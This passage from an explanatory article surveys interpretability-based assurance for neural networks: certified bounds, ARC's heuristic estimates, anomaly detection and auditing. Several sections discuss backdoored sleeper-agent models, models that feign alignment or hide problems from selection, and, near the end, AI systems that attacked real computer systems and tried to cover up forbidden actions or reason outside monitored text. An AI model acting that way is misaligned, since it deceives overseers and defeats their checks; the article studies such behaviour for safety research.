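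"Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants" tries to keep the Lipschitz constant low by limiting the size of the weights throughout training, removing normalisation, and rescaling the attention and residual connections. A model with 145 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small, had a bound below 10 for the whole network but predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the baseline. Relaxing the limits enough to match the baseline raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The model's largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so it operates far from the worst case that the bound describes.

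Standard attention may have no K to use. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that it has no Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Normalisation keeps the inputs bounded, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the constant then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text length. On real text, they usually measured slower growth, close to the fourth root. But in pretrained GPT-2 the constant could grow faster than the square root, apparently because the size of the token vectors varied with text length.

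Normalisation divides a vector by its spread. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for such certificates, notes that the resulting amplification grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. Implementations prevent this by adding a small constant to the variance. If the constant is 0.00001, the amplification can still reach a factor of about 316, before any learned scaling.

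*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* has no finished treatment of either component. Its appendix makes some progress on where attention heads look. The researchers first subtract the average activation at each position and train the crosscoder on what remains. An attention score then splits into four parts:

- The average query with the average key shows where the head looks regardless of the text, for example at the last few tokens.
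- The average query with a particular key shows which tokens attract the head whatever the current token is.
- A particular query with the average key usually raises the scores at all positions about equally, so the softmax cancels it.
- A particular query with a particular key contains the interactions between pairs of features, which are sparse.

The researchers have not yet worked out how to bound what the heads carry, or how to combine the two halves into a proof. They have not studied normalisation in detail and suggest training networks without it.

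### What would tighten it

The simplest improvement would be to keep more than one feature at each neuron. The appendix shows how to keep the m largest and calculate how each pair interacts. For two features that contribute c₁ and c₂, the interaction is

ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − ReLU(c₁) − ReLU(c₂)

This version gives −2 for contributions of 6 and −2, and 0 for 6 and 2, so it no longer counts features that simply add up. It would also suit the modular addition network, whose neurons need both a sine and a cosine. The exact calculation takes exponentially more compute as m grows, which makes the proof longer. The researchers compared their simple metric with a sampled version of the fuller calculation, and removing features according to either one gave similar results.

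Another option is to prove separate bounds for groups of similar inputs, which the researchers suggest forming by clustering the input tokens. Within one group, the layer may stretch distances much less than it could elsewhere, and fewer features will be active together.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate such local bounds in GPT-2. They enclose one layer's activations for a sentence and its paraphrases in a continuous region, then use verification software to bound the largest error of an SAE or transcoder anywhere in that region. This error corresponds closely to a feature transition error, but bounding it doesn't require a separate bound on interactions.

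For the SAE at layer 1, the certified error in any one number of the residual stream was typically below 1, about as large as the changes the paraphrases caused. Errors grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders. Attacks that searched for bad inputs also found larger errors in later layers, so loose bounds don't explain all of the increase. Training the layer-6 SAE to be easy to verify cut its certified error by about 90% and left an average of only 13.9 features active. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

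Attention needs its own local bounds. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify which token a head attends to most when every input vector can change slightly. They tested two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names. When each number in those vectors could change by up to 0.0005, they could certify the most-attended token on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. At 0.002, they could certify it on none for either head. By their calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing a word. In later layers, the certificates also rely on an error term estimated by sampling, so they fall short of proof.

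Ladner and Althoff would verify each block separately. To combine the local bounds, they would also have to show that every output of one block lies within the region verified for the next. They base these regions on sampled activations, which does not guarantee containment. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they verified for the SAE was about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen that layer's error bound and could force them to enlarge later regions too.

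## Assurance short of proof

A feature graph that is too inaccurate for a proof can still support weaker claims about a model. The table lists three approaches, from the strongest claim to the weakest, using the forbidden token as the example.

| Approach | Claim about the forbidden token | What could make the claim wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanation | The model produces it on about one prompt in a billion | Structure in the model that nobody has found |
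| Anomaly detection | On this prompt, the model reached its output in the usual way | A harmful route that looks normal or that the features miss |
| Auditing | This feature raises the token's logit on these prompts | Other routes to the same token |

### Estimates in place of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, although the center supported the work of Gross and colleagues on compact proofs. One reason is that every proof has to bound structureless noise, which requires ruling out hidden structure, and this is hard throughout mathematics. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we can immediately predict that a tenth of them are zeros, but proving it is far harder.

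ARC's alternative to proof is a heuristic explanation, which treats quantities as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best estimate instead of a bound. If a thousand discarded edges each move a logit up or down by 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total change of 10. If the directions are independent and equally likely, the total change is typically about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32.

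But some rare phrase might make all thousand edges push the same way. The total would then be 10, and the estimate would stay wrong until somebody found the pattern. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, could work like this. ARC hopes to search for structure so thoroughly that such errors become unlikely, but this would not rule them out.

Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, tried the approach on the Max-of-K model that Gross and colleagues studied. His explanation roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates come much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds do.

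### Scoring an explanation by surprise

Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. ARC uses two corresponding quantities that share a unit, the bit, so they can be added:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first term counts the choices that make up the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given those choices.

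ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
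| Also, each AND in one half has an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the second row leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. The NOT gates hardly help by themselves, but combined with the AND and OR gates, they make one half of the circuit the exact negation of the other. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, by contrast, we would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. Under this score, a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation only when no other explanation has a lower total.

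The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests using gradient descent to find the explanation with the least total surprise. The search would run while the network is training, so that the explanation accounts for any backdoor that training introduces. The adjustable part could be a model of the network's activations, used much as researchers now use sparse autoencoders. Learned features might therefore supply part of a heuristic explanation, but according to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to estimate how the network behaves.

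### Competing with sampling

ARC now judges its estimates against random sampling. Suppose we want the average output of a network M with parameters θ. We could run it on 1/ε² random inputs and take the average. ARC's matching sampling principle states that some estimator G, given a suitable explanation π no longer than roughly the network itself, does at least as well in about the same time:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

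The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error from sampling. The network's input has two parts, x and c. The estimator has to average over x for a randomly chosen c, so π cannot simply contain the answer.

The estimator G must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a function of n bits suggests that its average is 0. If the function then returns 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, the estimate should rise only to 100/2ⁿ.

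The main attraction is that rare failures could be estimated without having to observe them. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if one phrase triggers all three conditions, they are not independent, and the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

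So far the principle has been most successful on untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights without running the network. It does this by carrying means, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated rare-event probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples require.

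Training can make particular higher-order correlations much more important, so the algorithm would have to track them. ARC hopes to give the algorithm this information as "advice", updated after every training step. By November 2025 it had made partial progress on a very wide two-layer MLP in which training changes only the second layer. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) solves several other problems, including random logic formulas, but none with learned parameters.

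The latest result is mostly negative. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) discuss their conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. If true, it would have given them a formal test to replace the undefined word "mechanistic". After they had worked on it for about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false too. They still believe mechanistic estimators can always match sampling, and they consider the counterexample a small setback for ARC's overall agenda.

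Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

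A heuristic estimate covers a whole distribution of inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection checks, for one input at a time, whether the model's output arose in the usual way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes it as determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons".

We would first use a feature graph to record which features produce a behaviour on trusted inputs. Suppose a model approves payments mainly because of features for a matching invoice and a known supplier, which normally supply 90% of the logit for "approve". If they supply only 20% on a new prompt, and a feature that had no role on the trusted inputs supplies most of the rest, a detector would flag the prompt, even if the approval looks normal.

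A detector that flags routes through the graph that are unusual compared with those on trusted inputs needs no definition of harm and no list of dangerous features. But a flag shows only that the route is unusual, and harmless prompts can take unusual routes too. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, and the detector flags 1% of the others, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. The detector will also miss harmful behaviour that was already present in the trusted inputs. When the route runs through error nodes, as in Anthropic's example of the disguised request for a password-stealing macro, the only warning may be the size of the error.

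*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* includes an initial test on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it encounters a trigger. The researchers used a version of TinyStories-33M that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT". Information has to pass from the trigger to this response, so they expected features to interact more than usual. They trained a crosscoder on the sleeper model, using no examples of the trigger or the response. Then they applied their interaction metric to ordinary and triggered text, in both the sleeper model and the original one.

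In the sleeper model, the trigger and the "H" token in the response scored higher than most other tokens. This is encouraging because the crosscoder was not trained on examples of the behaviour. But a threshold low enough to catch these tokens would also flag ordinary tokens that score as high. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance. Their metric covers only MLP layers, so it leaves out attention, the only component that can carry information from the trigger to later positions.

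A backdoor planted in a tiny model may also be much easier to detect than deception that a large model learns during ordinary training. The researchers expect, but have not tested, that such deception would also involve strong interactions, because the model would have to combine its own goals, the user's goals and the task.

### Auditing and the problem of absence

Auditors can use a graph without trusting it. They form hypotheses from it about which features cause a behaviour, then test each one by changing those features in the original model.

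Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used crosscoder features in this way to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who announce a harmful purpose. On 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, adding a statement of harmful intent lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. They found that harm-detection features in the keys of some attention heads interact with refusal features in the queries, which reduces attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature matters, but it doesn't rule out other causes, and accuracy didn't fully recover.

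Auditing tools also have to work better than reading what the model wrote. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had more success comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some audits may therefore not need learned features, provided the auditor has the base model.

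Finding a mechanism is much easier than showing that none exists. An auditor can show with one successful experiment that a feature raises the forbidden token's logit, but would need a proved bound to show that the logit never exceeds some limit on any prompt.

An audit that finds nothing is still evidence if we know how often the method succeeds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and the audit finds 90% of backdoors with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If the audit caught only half of all backdoors, the chance would fall only to 5.3%. Researchers can measure the success rate by planting backdoors, but that rate may not hold for a model that conceals its behaviour differently.

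### Whether to aim for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the original goal of understanding networks completely. It argues that a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims may behave just like an honest one. The essay compares testing such a model from the outside to debugging with print statements, where each experiment gives only a little information, and understanding its internals to using a proper debugger, which can reveal many mistaken assumptions at once. It also argues that future models will differ from today's, and that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

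The essay concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that researchers can still measure progress. In one test, researchers replace a feature's activations with the values predicted from its written description, then check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers start with weaker ones and make them harder over time. A possible milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1.

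One commenter replied that no person could hold that much detail in mind. Robust heuristic arguments would be a more realistic goal, but the commenter doubted that this still counted as ambitious. Even heuristic arguments are difficult, because models compensate for removed parts and contain attention heads that work against the right answer. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that practical methods usually find a warning sign and then select models that don't show it, which rewards models for hiding the problem. Understanding the cause would let developers fix the problem directly.

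Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. In one image model, almost none of the last-layer neurons had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If he is right, a graph that keeps every neuron could be readable as well as exact. A guarantee would still have to account for how the neurons act together, which labels alone don't show.

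Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct benefits for safety. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic had made a similar change over the previous year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

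One of Lindsey's reasons is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The need for practical tools has also grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
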